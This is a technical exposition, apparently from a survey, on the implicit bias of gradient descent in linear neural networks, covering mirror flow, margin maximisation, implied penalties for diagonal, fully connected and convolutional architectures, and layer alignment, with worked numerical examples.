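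A simplified version of their loop shows where the depth condition comes from. Near zero the loss gradient is almost constant, so treat it as a fixed vector of length 1. Go in a straight line along this vector from distance R on one side of the origin to distance R on the other, and return around a half-circle. The integral of the transformed gradient is

2R^(3−2/L) [L²/(3L − 2) − 1].

This quantity is positive at every depth of 3 or more but zero at depths 1 and 2, so a proof for depth 2 needs further assumptions about the loss. The theorem shows that no penalty can reproduce the whole training path, but a penalty may still describe where training ends.

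### Gradient steps in different coordinates

A change of geometry can sometimes do what an added penalty cannot. Mirror flow applies ordinary gradient steps to a transformed version of β. It uses a strictly convex function φ, the potential, and follows

d∇φ(β)/dt = −∇ℒ(β), or equivalently dβ/dt = −[∇²φ(β)]⁻¹∇ℒ(β).

Mirror flow with potential φ(β) = ½‖β‖₂² is the same as training the linear classifier β directly by gradient flow. Gradient flow on the factorised network is also a mirror flow if, for some φ, J Jᵀ is the inverse of the Hessian ∇²φ(β), where J is the Jacobian of β with respect to the network's weights.

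The doubled diagonal network β = w₊² − w₋², with every weight starting at α, passes this test. In each coordinate, w₊ grows at the same relative rate as w₋ shrinks, or the reverse, so their product remains α². The matrix J Jᵀ has diagonal entries 4(w₊ᵢ² + w₋ᵢ²), which are therefore equal to 4√(βᵢ² + 4α⁴). Dividing by the square root and integrating gives

d/dt arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = −4gᵢ.

βᵢ follows a complicated path, but arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) moves by plain gradient steps, four times as fast as in direct training. Woodworth and colleagues derived the corresponding potential, the hyperbolic entropy, in their study of squared loss.

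Arcsinh is almost linear near zero and logarithmic far from it. For the training point (1, 2), the second transformed coordinate is always twice the first, so β₂/β₁ = √(4 + β₁²/α⁴). This ratio is about 2, as in direct training, when β₁ is much smaller than α², but it rises to about 10.2 when β₁ = 10α².

Azulay and colleagues give the condition for a matrix H(β) to be a Hessian: the derivative of H_ij with respect to β_k must equal the derivative of H_ik with respect to β_j. A diagonal matrix satisfies this if each entry depends only on its own coordinate of β, but the inverse of J Jᵀ for a fully connected network does not. To fix this, they multiply H by a positive number that depends on β, which changes how fast β moves along its path but not the path itself.

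At depth 2 with balanced layers, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimization by Reparametrization* that the path is a mirror flow with rescaled time, although the impossibility theorem rules out a gradient flow on any function in the usual geometry. The mirror flow's potential is ⅔‖β‖₂^(3/2). The same calculation at depth L gives a potential proportional to ‖β‖₂^(1+1/L), whose level sets are spheres at every depth. Vega and colleagues prove convergence only when some finite β minimises the loss, so their theorems do not cover separable classification.

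### From the potential to the margin

In separable classification β goes to infinity, so the limiting direction depends on the shape of the potential far from the origin. Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data*, describe that shape with a horizon function. Take the set of all β with φ(β) ≤ c, divide it by the length of its longest vector, and let c grow. If the rescaled sets converge to a shape with the origin in its interior, the horizon function φ∞ is the norm whose unit ball is that shape. (The shape need not be symmetric, in which case φ∞(β) and φ∞(−β) can differ.)

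Their theorem covers losses with exponential tails and smooth, strictly convex potentials that satisfy some technical conditions. One of these is that the length of ∇φ(β) must go to infinity as β does. If the problem

minimise φ∞(β) subject to yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n

has a unique solution, mirror flow converges to its direction.

The proof follows the argument for direct training, with ∇φ(β) in place of β. Because ∇φ(β) grows without bound, its starting value and the early steps become negligible, and its limiting direction is a nonnegative combination of support vectors. It is also perpendicular to the level set of φ through β, and that level set increasingly resembles a level set of φ∞. These two facts are the KKT conditions for the minimisation problem. The problem is convex, so any point that satisfies them is an optimum.

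For the hyperbolic entropy, φ∞ is proportional to the ℓ1 norm, so mirror flow reaches the ℓ1 max-margin classifier. The potential grows like Σᵢ |βᵢ| ln|βᵢ|, and far from the origin the logarithms are almost the same for all coordinates of comparable size, so the level sets slowly approach the shape of an ℓ1 ball as they grow. With α = 1 and two inputs, the level set through (10, 0) crosses the diagonal at about (6.5, 6.5), while a circle would cross it at (7.1, 7.1) and an ℓ1 ball at (5, 5). The level set through (100, 0) crosses at about (58, 58), and the one through (1,000,000, 0) at about (526,000, 526,000).

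The geometry approaches the ℓ1 shape slowly, and β itself grows only logarithmically with time. Jacobs and Montúfar show that it can take exponentially long before the ℓ1 norm describes the geometry well. For a linear classifier, the exponent in their bound is proportional to 2α²d, so with α = 1 and d = 100 inputs it is 200 times a constant. A small α avoids this delay by keeping the exponent small.

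### Why the theorem stops at depth 2

For the deeper network β = w₊^L − w₋^L, gradient flow is still a mirror flow, but its potential violates the condition on ∇φ. Let Sᵢ be the negative gradient −gᵢ accumulated over training. Solving the equations for w₊ and w₋ gives, for L ≥ 3,

βᵢ = α^L [(1 − cSᵢ)^(−L/(L−2)) − (1 + cSᵢ)^(−L/(L−2))], with c = L(L − 2)α^(L−2).

βᵢ goes to infinity as Sᵢ approaches the finite value 1/c. At depth 3 with α = 1, this value is ⅓, which Sᵢ can never reach, and βᵢ is about 1,000 when Sᵢ = 0.30 and about a million when Sᵢ = 0.33. Sᵢ equals entry i of ∇φ(β) up to a constant factor, so ∇φ stays bounded however large β becomes. The early part of training therefore keeps a fixed share of the total, and the proof step that discards it fails.

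The theorem's conclusion can also fail for deeper diagonal networks. The slope of the potential levels off at the same value in every coordinate, so the horizon function is proportional to the ℓ1 norm at every depth. If the theorem still applied, these networks would all converge to the ℓ1 max-margin classifier. According to earlier results cited by Pesme and colleagues, they instead converge to a KKT point of a non-convex problem that replaces the ℓ1 norm with Σᵢ |βᵢ|^(2/L). This point can differ from the ℓ1 max-margin classifier.

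With squared loss the solution is finite, and Woodworth and colleagues obtain the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm at every depth of 2 or more as α approaches zero. For classification, Jacobs and Montúfar extend the horizon function to mirror flow on the parameters of nonlinear homogeneous networks, but they also require ∇φ to grow without bound. Deeper diagonal networks need an argument about the size of the layer parameters.

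## From small parameters to a penalty on the classifier

The layer parameters w grow without bound, unlike the transformed predictor of a deep diagonal network, so the argument for direct training applies again with w in place of β. Training therefore favours parameter vectors that reach a given margin with a small sum of squares. The architecture determines how large that sum must be to represent a predictor β, so the preference for small parameters becomes a penalty on β.

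### Where the layer parameters end up

Write ‖w‖₂² for the sum of the squares of all parameters in all layers, and consider the problem

minimise ‖w‖₂² subject to yₙ⟨P(w), xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under some assumptions, gradient descent on any homogeneous polynomial map P converges in direction to a KKT point of this problem. The KKT conditions are those of the support vector machine, with scores computed from P(w), except that β̂ = Σₙ αₙzₙ becomes

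w = J(w)ᵀ Σₙ αₙzₙ.

Here J is again the Jacobian of P, which is the identity in direct training.

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of J(w)ᵀz to w, where z = −∇ℒ(β). Suppose the directions of w and z converge to w∞ and z∞. Because P has degree L, J has degree L − 1, so the direction of J(w)ᵀz depends only on the directions of w and z. Late steps therefore point nearly along J(w∞)ᵀz∞. Since the norm of w grows without bound, the late steps outweigh the starting weights and the early steps, so w∞ also points along J(w∞)ᵀz∞. Under the exponential loss, z∞ is a nonnegative combination of support vectors, as in direct training, which gives the KKT conditions.

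The argument would break down if J(w∞)ᵀz∞ were zero, because smaller terms could then decide the direction. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, J(w)w = L·P(w), excludes this:

⟨w∞, J(w∞)ᵀz∞⟩ = L⟨P(w∞), z∞⟩ > 0.

The right side is positive because P(w∞) gives every support vector a positive score.

The 2018 theorem's main assumptions are that the loss goes to zero, w converges in direction to a classifier with positive margin, and ∇ℒ(β) converges in direction. All three concern the end of training, so nobody can check them beforehand. Later work removed them for gradient flow.

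### A margin that never falls

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, needed only that the total loss drops below a threshold at some time. For the exponential loss the threshold is 1. Every term of the sum is then below 1, so every score is positive. For the logistic loss the threshold is ln 2. (An independent theorem by Nacson and colleagues from the same year still assumed that the loss goes to zero and that w converges in direction.)

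Their proof is about the normalised margin, which is the lowest score divided by ‖w‖₂^L. It equals the lowest score after scaling w to length 1. This quantity can dip for short periods, so Lyu and Li replace the lowest score with ln(1/ℒ) and study the smoothed margin

γ̃(w) = ln(1/ℒ) / ‖w‖₂^L.

The loss is a sum of N terms, the largest of which comes from the lowest score, so ln(1/ℒ) lies between the lowest score minus ln N and the lowest score. The smoothed margin is therefore below the normalised margin by at most (ln N)/‖w‖₂^L, which goes to zero as ‖w‖₂ grows.

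To see why the smoothed margin cannot fall under gradient flow, write qₙ for the score of point n. Euler's theorem gives

⟨w, dw/dt⟩ = L Σₙ qₙ exp(−qₙ) ≥ L ℒ ln(1/ℒ),

because every qₙ is at least ln(1/ℒ). The loss falls at the rate ‖dw/dt‖₂², so ln(1/ℒ) has relative growth rate

‖dw/dt‖₂² / (ℒ ln(1/ℒ)) ≥ L‖dw/dt‖₂² / ⟨w, dw/dt⟩ ≥ L⟨w, dw/dt⟩ / ‖w‖₂².

The last expression is the relative growth rate of ‖w‖₂^L, the denominator of γ̃, so the numerator grows at least as fast in relative terms. The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. It is strict unless w moves straight outward, so any change in the direction of w raises the smoothed margin.

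This is the margin of w, and it can rise while the ℓ2 margin of β falls. For example, a balanced depth-2 diagonal network trained on the point (1, 2) from β = (3, 1) follows the curve β₂ = (β₁/3)². Along this curve ‖w‖₂² = 2(β₁ + β₂), and the smoothed and normalised margins are equal because there is only one training point.

| β | Loss | Normalised margin of w | ℓ2 margin of β |
|---|---|---|---|
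| (3, 1) | 0.007 | 0.625 | 1.58 |
| (18, 36) | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.833 | 2.24 |
| (90, 900) | e⁻¹⁸⁹⁰ | 0.955 | 2.09 |
| Limit, direction (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

During training, the classifier passes through the ℓ2 max-margin direction, (1, 2), and keeps turning. The limit can be so remote that a computer would run out of numerical precision long before the loss fell to the value in the second row.

The normalised margin has a finite maximum, so the smoothed margin can rise only by a finite amount. Lyu and Li measure time by ln ‖w‖₂, which goes to infinity. In this time, the smoothed margin's relative growth rate is at least L times the squared speed at which w turns. The total rise is finite but the time is infinite, so the turning speed must come arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily late times. Whenever w barely turns, it is nearly parallel to the negative gradient, which makes it an approximate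 KKT point after rescaling. From this they prove that every limit point of w/‖w‖₂ lies in the direction of an exact KKT point.

By their theorem, ‖w‖₂ grows like (ln t)^(1/L), so β grows like ln t at every depth, just as in direct training. The results on limit points also hold for gradient descent with a small constant step size, provided that the network is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters. Linear networks meet this condition because their outputs are polynomials in w. For other losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, the smoothed margin replaces ln(1/ℒ) with the score at which a single point would have loss ℒ.

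As with the margins of β, minimising ‖w‖₂² under the constraints is the same as maximising the normalised margin, because a unit vector with normalised margin γ must be scaled to length γ^(−1/L) for its lowest score to reach 1, and this length decreases as γ grows.

### Whether the direction settles

Lyu and Li's argument does not show that w/‖w‖₂ has only one limit point. If the turning speed at clock time s were 1/s, the squared speeds would add up to a finite amount, consistent with the argument, but the speeds would not, so the direction could keep turning forever, ever more slowly. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which this happens, based on the "Mexican hat", a standard example of a surface on which gradient flow circles without settling.

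*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that the path of w/‖w‖₂ has finite length for a broad class of homogeneous networks, so the direction converges. The proof requires the network's output to be definable in an o-minimal structure that includes the exponential function, which roughly means that the output cannot oscillate endlessly. Polynomials meet this condition, so all the linear networks here do too.

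Their proof bounds the turning by the rise in the smoothed margin. Let a be the limit of γ̃. For large t, the remaining length of the path is at most a constant times Ψ(a − γ̃), where Ψ is an increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0. This bound is finite and shrinks to zero as γ̃ approaches a. Ji and Telgarsky also prove that the angle between w and the negative gradient tends to zero when the network is smooth enough. Lyu and Li had shown only that the angle becomes small at some moments, which left open whether it could grow again.

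*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) combines the two results into one theorem. Once the loss is small enough, gradient flow drives it to zero, w goes to infinity, and the direction of w converges to that of a KKT point. The theorem requires none of the three assumptions from 2018, but it still requires training to reach a small loss, which can fail to happen, for instance when all the weights start at zero.

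Ji and Telgarsky proved their result for gradient flow and left finite steps as an open problem. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves that, under a stronger separability condition, gradient descent on the exponential loss converges in direction to a KKT point even for networks that are only nearly homogeneous. For stochastic subgradient descent, *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) shows that the limit points are KKT directions if the normalised margin tends to a positive number, but that only a weaker stationarity condition holds if it tends to zero. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows, without assuming a particular algorithm, that a limit point satisfies the KKT conditions whenever the loss decays and the gradients align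 with the parameters, under a notion of alignment suited to the norm concerned.

### Why the loss tail and homogeneity both matter

With a polynomial tail, points other than the support vectors keep a share of the gradient, as they do in direct training. The equation w = J(w)ᵀ Σₙ αₙzₙ would then need positive multipliers for points whose scores exceed 1. For example, in direct training on the signed points (1, 2) and (1, −1), a loss that decays like 1/m² drives β toward the direction (1, 0.068), which is 3.9° from the max-margin direction.

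With squared loss, a finite w fits the data. The loss has no tail to keep w growing, so the starting weights never become negligible. Gunasekar and colleagues describe the implicit bias of matrix factorisation here as much more fragile.

Homogeneity makes the number 1 in the constraints arbitrary. If P is homogeneous, requiring scores of at least 100 instead of 1 multiplies the optimal w by 100^(1/L) and leaves its direction unchanged. Without homogeneity, the direction can depend on the required score. Suppose the first coordinate of β has one layer and the second has two, so that β = (w, uv). The cheapest way to produce β costs β₁² + 2|β₂|. For the training point (1, 2) and a required score of m ≥ ½, the optimum is

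β = (½, (m − ½)/2).

For m = 1 this is (0.5, 0.25), which points along (2, 1), but for m = 100 it is (0.5, 49.75), almost on the second axis. The scores pass through all these values during training, so no fixed m describes the outcome. As m grows, the one-layer coordinate becomes negligible. Vardi mentions a related result for sums of homogeneous networks of different degrees, which suggests that training may favour solutions that discard the networks of lowest degree.

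### The cheapest layers for a given classifier

To find out what small parameters imply for the classifier, split the minimisation over w into two stages. For each β, find the cheapest layers that produce it, and then choose the best β. The cost from the first stage is the implied penalty,

R(β) = min ‖w‖₂² over all w with P(w) = β,

and the second stage is the problem

minimise R(β) subject to yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

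If w is a global minimiser of the parameter problem, then P(w) is a global minimiser of this problem over β. Conversely, if β is optimal here, any smallest-norm w with P(w) = β solves the parameter problem.

Gunasekar and colleagues compute R for all three architectures with the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For nonnegative numbers a₁, …, a_L it states that

a₁ + … + a_L ≥ L(a₁a₂⋯a_L)^(1/L),

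with equality only when all the numbers are equal.

**Diagonal networks.** Each coordinate has its own weights, so the costs add. In coordinate i, apply the inequality to the squared weights:

w₁ᵢ² + … + w_Lᵢ² ≥ L|w₁ᵢ⋯w_Lᵢ|^(2/L) = L|βᵢ|^(2/L).

Equality holds when every weight has magnitude |βᵢ|^(1/L). At depth 2, for example, 9 costs 18 as 3 × 3 but 82 as 9 × 1. Adding the coordinates gives

R(β) = L Σᵢ |βᵢ|^(2/L) = L‖β‖_{2/L}^{2/L},

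where ‖β‖_p = (Σᵢ |βᵢ|^p)^(1/p). At depth 2 the penalty is 2‖β‖₁. For larger L, the exponent 2/L is below 1, ‖β‖_{2/L} is no longer a true norm, and the penalty is no longer convex. The doubled form β = w₊^L − w₋^L has the same penalty without the factor L.

Depth changes how spreading weight over several coordinates affects the penalty. Replacing a single weight of 1 in β with two weights of ½ halves the penalty in direct training, where the penalty is ‖β‖₂². The same replacement leaves the penalty unchanged at depth 2 and raises it by 41% at depth 4.

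**Fully connected networks.** The length of a product of matrices is at most the product of their lengths, where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Therefore

‖w₁‖₂² + … + ‖w_L‖₂² ≥ L(‖w₁‖₂⋯‖w_L‖₂)^(2/L) ≥ L‖β‖₂^(2/L).

Each balanced layer has length ‖β‖₂^(1/L), so balanced layers attain this bound and R(β) = L‖β‖₂^(2/L). At every depth L, this penalty increases with ‖β‖₂, so minimising it under the constraints gives the ℓ2 max-margin classifier.

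**Convolutional networks.** These become diagonal networks after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of d numbers as a combination of d frequencies:

β̂[k] = (1/√d) Σⱼ β[j] exp(−2πijk/d), with j and k running from 0 to d − 1.

(In the exponent, i is the imaginary unit.) Circular convolution multiplies frequencies separately, so

β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k]ŵ₂[k]⋯ŵ_L[k].

The transform also preserves the sum of squares of each layer. The diagonal calculation therefore applies to each frequency, with absolute values of complex numbers, and gives

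R(β) = L Σₖ |β̂[k]|^(2/L) = L‖β̂‖_{2/L}^{2/L}.

We can attain it by giving every ŵ_l[k] the magnitude |β̂[k]|^(1/L) and putting all the phases in one layer. The resulting filters are real because β is real.

For fully connected and diagonal networks, the factorisation of a given classifier β with the smallest parameter norm has balanced layers. Gradient flow keeps any imbalance fixed while the weights grow, so late in training the network is close, relative to the size of its weights, to the smallest-norm factorisation of its current β.

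### The three answers at depth 2

The penalties explain the directions in the earlier table for the training point (1, 2). The constraint is β₁ + 2β₂ ≥ 1 in every case.

The fully connected penalty is 2‖β‖₂, so among vectors with a score of 1 it is smallest for the shortest one. That vector is (0.2, 0.4), the training point divided by its squared length, and it points along (1, 2).

In the diagonal network, the penalty is 2(|β₁| + |β₂|). One unit of β₁ adds as much to the penalty as one unit of β₂, but it raises the score by only 1, while one unit of β₂ raises it by 2. The solution with the smallest penalty is therefore (0, 0.5), which uses only the second coordinate.

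For the convolutional network with two inputs, the frequencies are β̂[0] = (β₁ + β₂)/√2 and β̂[1] = (β₁ − β₂)/√2. The penalty is

√2(|β₁ + β₂| + |β₁ − β₂|) = 2√2 max(|β₁|, |β₂|).

The penalty depends only on the larger entry, so raising the smaller one to match it does not increase the penalty. The solution is (⅓, ⅓), for which β̂[1] is zero. The next table gives the penalty for all three solutions in each architecture.

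| Architecture | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.5) | (⅓, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | **0.894** | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Diagonal | 1.200 | **1.000** | 1.333 |
| Convolutional | 1.131 | 1.414 | **0.943** |

Each number is the smallest sum of squared parameters with which that architecture can produce that classifier at a score of 1. The diagonal network's minimum of 1.000 corresponds to the normalised margin of 1 that it approached in the previous table.

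### Same minimisers, different stationary points

The table compares global minimisers, but gradient flow is only guaranteed to reach a KKT point of the parameter problem. The parameter and penalty problems have matching global minimisers, but their KKT points need not match. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that a stationary point in parameter space may correspond to a β that merely satisfies the constraints.

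The depth-2 diagonal network shows how this can happen. Let s = Σₙ αₙzₙ. In coordinate i, the parameter conditions are

uᵢ = sᵢvᵢ and vᵢ = sᵢuᵢ.

If βᵢ is nonzero, the parameter conditions and the ℓ1 problem both require sᵢ to be +1 or −1, matching the sign of βᵢ. If βᵢ is zero, the ℓ1 problem requires |sᵢ| ≤ 1, but the parameter conditions hold with uᵢ = vᵢ = 0 for any sᵢ. For example, with the training point (1, 2), the weights u = v = (1, 0) satisfy every parameter condition with s = (1, 2), although β = (1, 0) has twice the ℓ1 norm of the optimum.

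Lyu and Li prove that a KKT point is optimal in a more limited sense. If each score is replaced with its linear approximation around the limiting weights, the signed training point zₙ becomes the feature vector J(w)ᵀzₙ. The limiting weights, suitably scaled, are the hard-margin support vector machine solution for these features. With u = v = (1, 0), however, the features don't depend on the second input coordinate, so the weights can be optimal in this sense even when that coordinate would be useful. For linear networks, Vardi and colleagues prove that each layer is also optimal when all the other layers stay fixed. Any improvement must therefore change at least two layers at once. In this example, u₂ and v₂ must both change, because raising u₂ alone has no effect while v₂ is zero.

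Gunasekar and colleagues suspected in 2018 that the limit of gradient descent might always be at least a local minimum of the parameter problem, but Vardi and colleagues later found counterexamples in diagonal and convolutional networks. For homogeneous networks with an explicit penalty, Lyu and Li cite a result of Wei and colleagues that the global minimisers of the loss plus λ‖w‖₂² approach the maximum normalised margin as λ goes to zero. Gradient descent without the penalty follows a single path from its starting point and can miss that optimum.

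At depth 3 or more, the penalty problem can have several stationary points. The slope of |βᵢ|^(2/L) is infinite at zero, so a zero coordinate places no restriction on sᵢ. For the point (1, 2) and a depth-3 diagonal network, (0, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.1) are all stationary, with penalties of 1.89, 3.00 and 3.23. If we know only that training reaches a stationary point of the correct penalty, we can't tell which of these it reaches.

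The gap closes only with more information about the architecture or the path. In fully connected networks, the KKT condition for the first layer alone makes β a nonnegative combination of support vectors, which is enough for the ℓ2 maximum margin. In depth-2 diagonal networks, the missing condition |sᵢ| ≤ 1 has to come from the training dynamics. If zᵢ is entry i of −∇ℒ(β), gradient flow gives

d(uᵢ + vᵢ)/dt = zᵢ(uᵢ + vᵢ).

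When zᵢ is positive, uᵢ + vᵢ grows exponentially at a rate set by zᵢ. A coordinate with sᵢ = 2 eventually outgrows one with sᵢ = 1, unless its uᵢ + vᵢ starts at exactly zero. Gunasekar and colleagues make the same comparison between frequencies for depth-2 convolutional networks.

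## Fully connected networks: why depth drops out

In a fully connected network with one output, the first layer's KKT condition is enough to fix the direction of β. Write b = w₂⋯w_L for the product of the later layers, so that β = w₁b, and let s = Σₙ αₙzₙ as before. The first layer's part of the condition w = J(w)ᵀs is

w₁ = s bᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by b gives β = ‖b‖₂² s. So β is a nonnegative combination of support vectors and gives every training point a score of at least 1. Only the ℓ2 max-margin classifier has both properties, as shown for direct training. Depth affects only the positive factor ‖b‖₂², which does not change the direction of β.

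The same condition makes w₁ rank one, because every column of s bᵀ is a multiple of s. For the second layer, it gives w₂ = ‖s‖₂² b cᵀ, where c is the product of the layers after it. The first layer's output always lies along b, and the second layer responds only to input along b, so the second layer has no weight in directions that the first layer never outputs.

This short proof relies on the theorem that w converges in direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) did not yet have that theorem in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, and instead proved that the layers line up by assuming conditions on the starting weights.

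### How the layers line up

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices σpqᵀ, where the positive numbers σ are its singular values, the p's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the q's. Let σ_l be the largest singular value of layer w_l, and let p_l and q_l be the corresponding unit vectors on the input and output sides.

Ji and Telgarsky assume that the starting weights are not a critical point and that the average training loss starts at or below ℓ(0), the loss of the zero predictor. For example, both conditions hold if the first layer is zero and the others are chosen so that b is not zero. Under gradient flow, the loss then tends to zero and every layer grows without bound. Each layer divided by its length approaches the rank-one matrix p_l q_lᵀ, and the angle between the lines along q_l and p_{l+1} shrinks to zero. These results hold for any smooth decreasing loss that tends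 to zero at large positive scores and to infinity at very negative ones, including losses with polynomial tails.

The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so the integral of that squared length over all time cannot exceed the initial loss. Suppose, for contradiction, that the layers stayed bounded. After a short time the loss is below ℓ(0) by at least a fixed amount, so β stays away from zero, and so does b. The first layer's gradient, which has length ‖b‖₂‖∇ℒ(β)‖₂, would then stay above some positive constant, and the integral would exceed the initial loss. At least one layer must therefore grow without bound, and because gradient flow conserves the differences between the layers' squared lengths, all of them do.

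The balance law prevents long layers from cancelling one another and leaving a short product. Exactly balanced layers all have rank one. From other starts, w_{L−1}ᵀw_{L−1} differs from the rank-one matrix w_Lw_Lᵀ only by a constant, so all but one of the singular values of w_{L−1} stay bounded. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer, back to the first. Ji and Telgarsky show that a layer's squared length exceeds σ_l² by at most a constant. Once the layers are long and aligned, b is long too. If the loss then stayed above some positive level, the first layer's gradient would again be too large for too long.

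One example of the rank-one limit is a network with two inputs and two hidden units, where w₁ starts at the identity matrix and w₂ at zero. The balance law becomes w₁ᵀw₁ = I + w₂w₂ᵀ, so one singular value of w₁ grows and the other stays at 1 throughout training.

| Length of β | Larger singular value of w₁ | Smaller singular value | Larger value ÷ length of w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
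| 10 | 3.24 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 10.02 | 1 | 0.995 |

The smaller component never decays, and it becomes negligible only because the other one grows.

### The turn towards the maximum margin

To determine the direction of β, Ji and Telgarsky restrict the loss to the exponential or logistic and assume that the support vectors span the whole input space. Their result then holds for almost all data sets. Because the layers align, β becomes parallel to p₁, so they only have to show that the first layer turns towards the max-margin direction.

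If the support vectors span the space, moving β sideways, meaning perpendicular to the max-margin direction, lowers the score of at least one support vector by at least a fixed amount a per unit moved. Under the exponential loss, that support vector's contribution to the gradient grows exponentially as its score falls. Once the sideways part of β is longer than (1 + ln N)/a, this contribution outweighs any that would lengthen the sideways part further. If the first layer's sideways part became a substantial share of the layer, alignment would make β's sideways part long as well, and the gradient would stop the sideways growth. Because the first layer as a whole grows without bound, its sideways share tends to zero.

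Without the spanning assumption, β could move in some direction without changing any support vector's score, and a would be zero. The support vectors only need to span the same subspace as the full data set, because the gradient always lies in that subspace.

Ji and Telgarsky found that a 4-layer network and a directly trained classifier converged to the same max-margin predictor on synthetic data. In each layer of the network, the ratio of the largest singular value to the layer's length approached 1 as the loss fell. A 3-layer network trained on two well-separated circles of points also matched the directly trained classifier, and plots of the data after each layer showed the circles flattening towards a line. Rank-one layers should produce this flattening, since each hidden layer ends up carrying essentially one number per point, a multiple of that point's score. These experiments are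 illustrations on easy data, but they show the alignment at finite training times, where the theorem gives no rate.

For the logistic loss, the theorem extends to gradient descent, but only with steps that shrink as the layers grow in length. If every layer has length at most R, the theorem requires a step size of at most 1/(2.5L²R^(2L−2)). With R = 10, that is 0.001 at depth 2 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at depth 4. The paper leaves practical step sizes to later work.

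### A start from which training fails

Without the condition on the initial loss, gradient flow can fail to classify the data correctly. Consider a two-layer network with one input, a single training point x = 1 with label +1, and the exponential loss. If w₁ and w₂ are the lists of weights into and out of the hidden units, the loss is exp(−⟨w₁, w₂⟩). Ji and Telgarsky start the network at w₁ = −w₂, with both nonzero, so the predictor is negative and the loss is above 1. Gradient flow keeps w₁ = −w₂ and shrinks both towards zero, so the loss falls towards 1 but never below it. Direct training from the same predictor would pass through zero and classify the point correctly.

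Only exact cancellation causes this failure. The sum w₁ + w₂ grows at the relative rate exp(−⟨w₁, w₂⟩), which is at least 1 while the predictor is negative. Even a sum of size 10⁻⁶ reaches size 1 after about 14 units of time, so a high initial loss usually only delays training here. But a theorem that guarantees zero loss must still exclude such starts, as Yun and colleagues also stress.

### Later proofs

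Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 theorem on directional convergence removed the assumption about support vectors but has a stricter starting condition. The total loss must start below ℓ(0), whereas the earlier theorem required the average loss to start at or below ℓ(0). With 100 training points and the exponential loss, the total must start below 1, while the earlier theorem allowed up to 100. Every point must therefore be classified correctly from the start.

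If training starts from a point that satisfies the 2018 condition, the loss tends to zero and so eventually meets the 2020 condition. The 2020 theorem then guarantees convergence to the ℓ2 max-margin direction, whether or not the support vectors span the space. Yun and colleagues also prove the ℓ2 result, as a special case of a theorem in which the layers converge to singular vectors of a tensor built from the data. For squared loss, they prove that fully connected networks reach the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm only in the limit of small initial weights.

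A network can produce the max-margin β with larger weights than it needs, for instance by giving one layer a large norm and another a small one, so a max-margin β doesn't imply that the layers themselves are optimal. Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow avoids this problem at every depth. Once the loss is small enough, w converges in direction to a global optimum of the parameter problem, not just a KKT point.

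The proof starts from the aligned rank-one limit, in which any initial imbalance has become negligible. After rescaling, all L layers have the same length C, and their product has length C^L, the smallest length that gives every point a score of at least 1. Any other set of layers that meets this condition must produce a β at least that long. By the formula for the implied penalty, its penalty is then at least LC², which is the penalty of the limiting layers.

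### The same endpoint at different speeds

Although the limit does not depend on depth, the rate of approach can. Suppose the single training point is again (1, 2) and training starts from β = (3, 1), 45° from the max-margin direction. The first layer's gradient is a multiple of (1, 2)bᵀ, so the part of w₁ perpendicular to (1, 2) never changes. In direct training, w₁ is β itself, so the perpendicular part of β stays constant while β grows. In a network, the later layers multiply the perpendicular part of w₁ by b. If the layers are balanced, b has length ‖β‖₂^(1−1/L), so the sine of the angle falls only like ‖β‖₂^(−1/L).

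| Length of β | Direct | Depth 2 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 45° | 45° | 45° |
| 31.6 | 4.1° | 12.9° | 23.4° |
| 316 | 0.4° | 4.1° | 12.9° |

In the second row the loss is already about 10⁻²⁸ or lower. On this data, a deep network that starts in the wrong direction stays noticeably off the max-margin direction for as long as anyone could train it.

The slowdown comes from a direction in which the data contribute no gradient. With the signed points (1, 2) and (1, −1), the support vectors span the plane, so no such direction exists. Under the balanced equation, the perpendicular part of β then converges to 0.231 at every depth, the same offset as in direct training. At a loss of 10⁻⁶, the angle is about 1.0° at depth 4 and 0.92° in direct training.

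Depth can also speed up the turning. Lin, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Faster Directional Convergence of Linear Neural Networks under Spherically Symmetric Data*, analysed gradient flow on the logistic loss from the beginning of training. Their inputs come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, such as a standard Gaussian, and a fixed unit vector v determines the labels. The loss is an average over the whole distribution, so there are points arbitrarily close to the boundary and the margin is zero. For balanced layers, the angle θ between β and v obeys

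d(cos θ)/dt = (c₀/π) sin²θ · ‖β‖₂^(1−2/L),

where c₀ is the average length of an input's projection onto a plane. The power of ‖β‖₂ comes from two competing effects. The network multiplies the sideways gradient by ‖β‖₂^(2−2/L), but a given sideways movement turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. The next table shows this power of ‖β‖₂, which sets how fast β turns at a given angle.

| Length of β | Direct | Depth 2 | Depth 4 |
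|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

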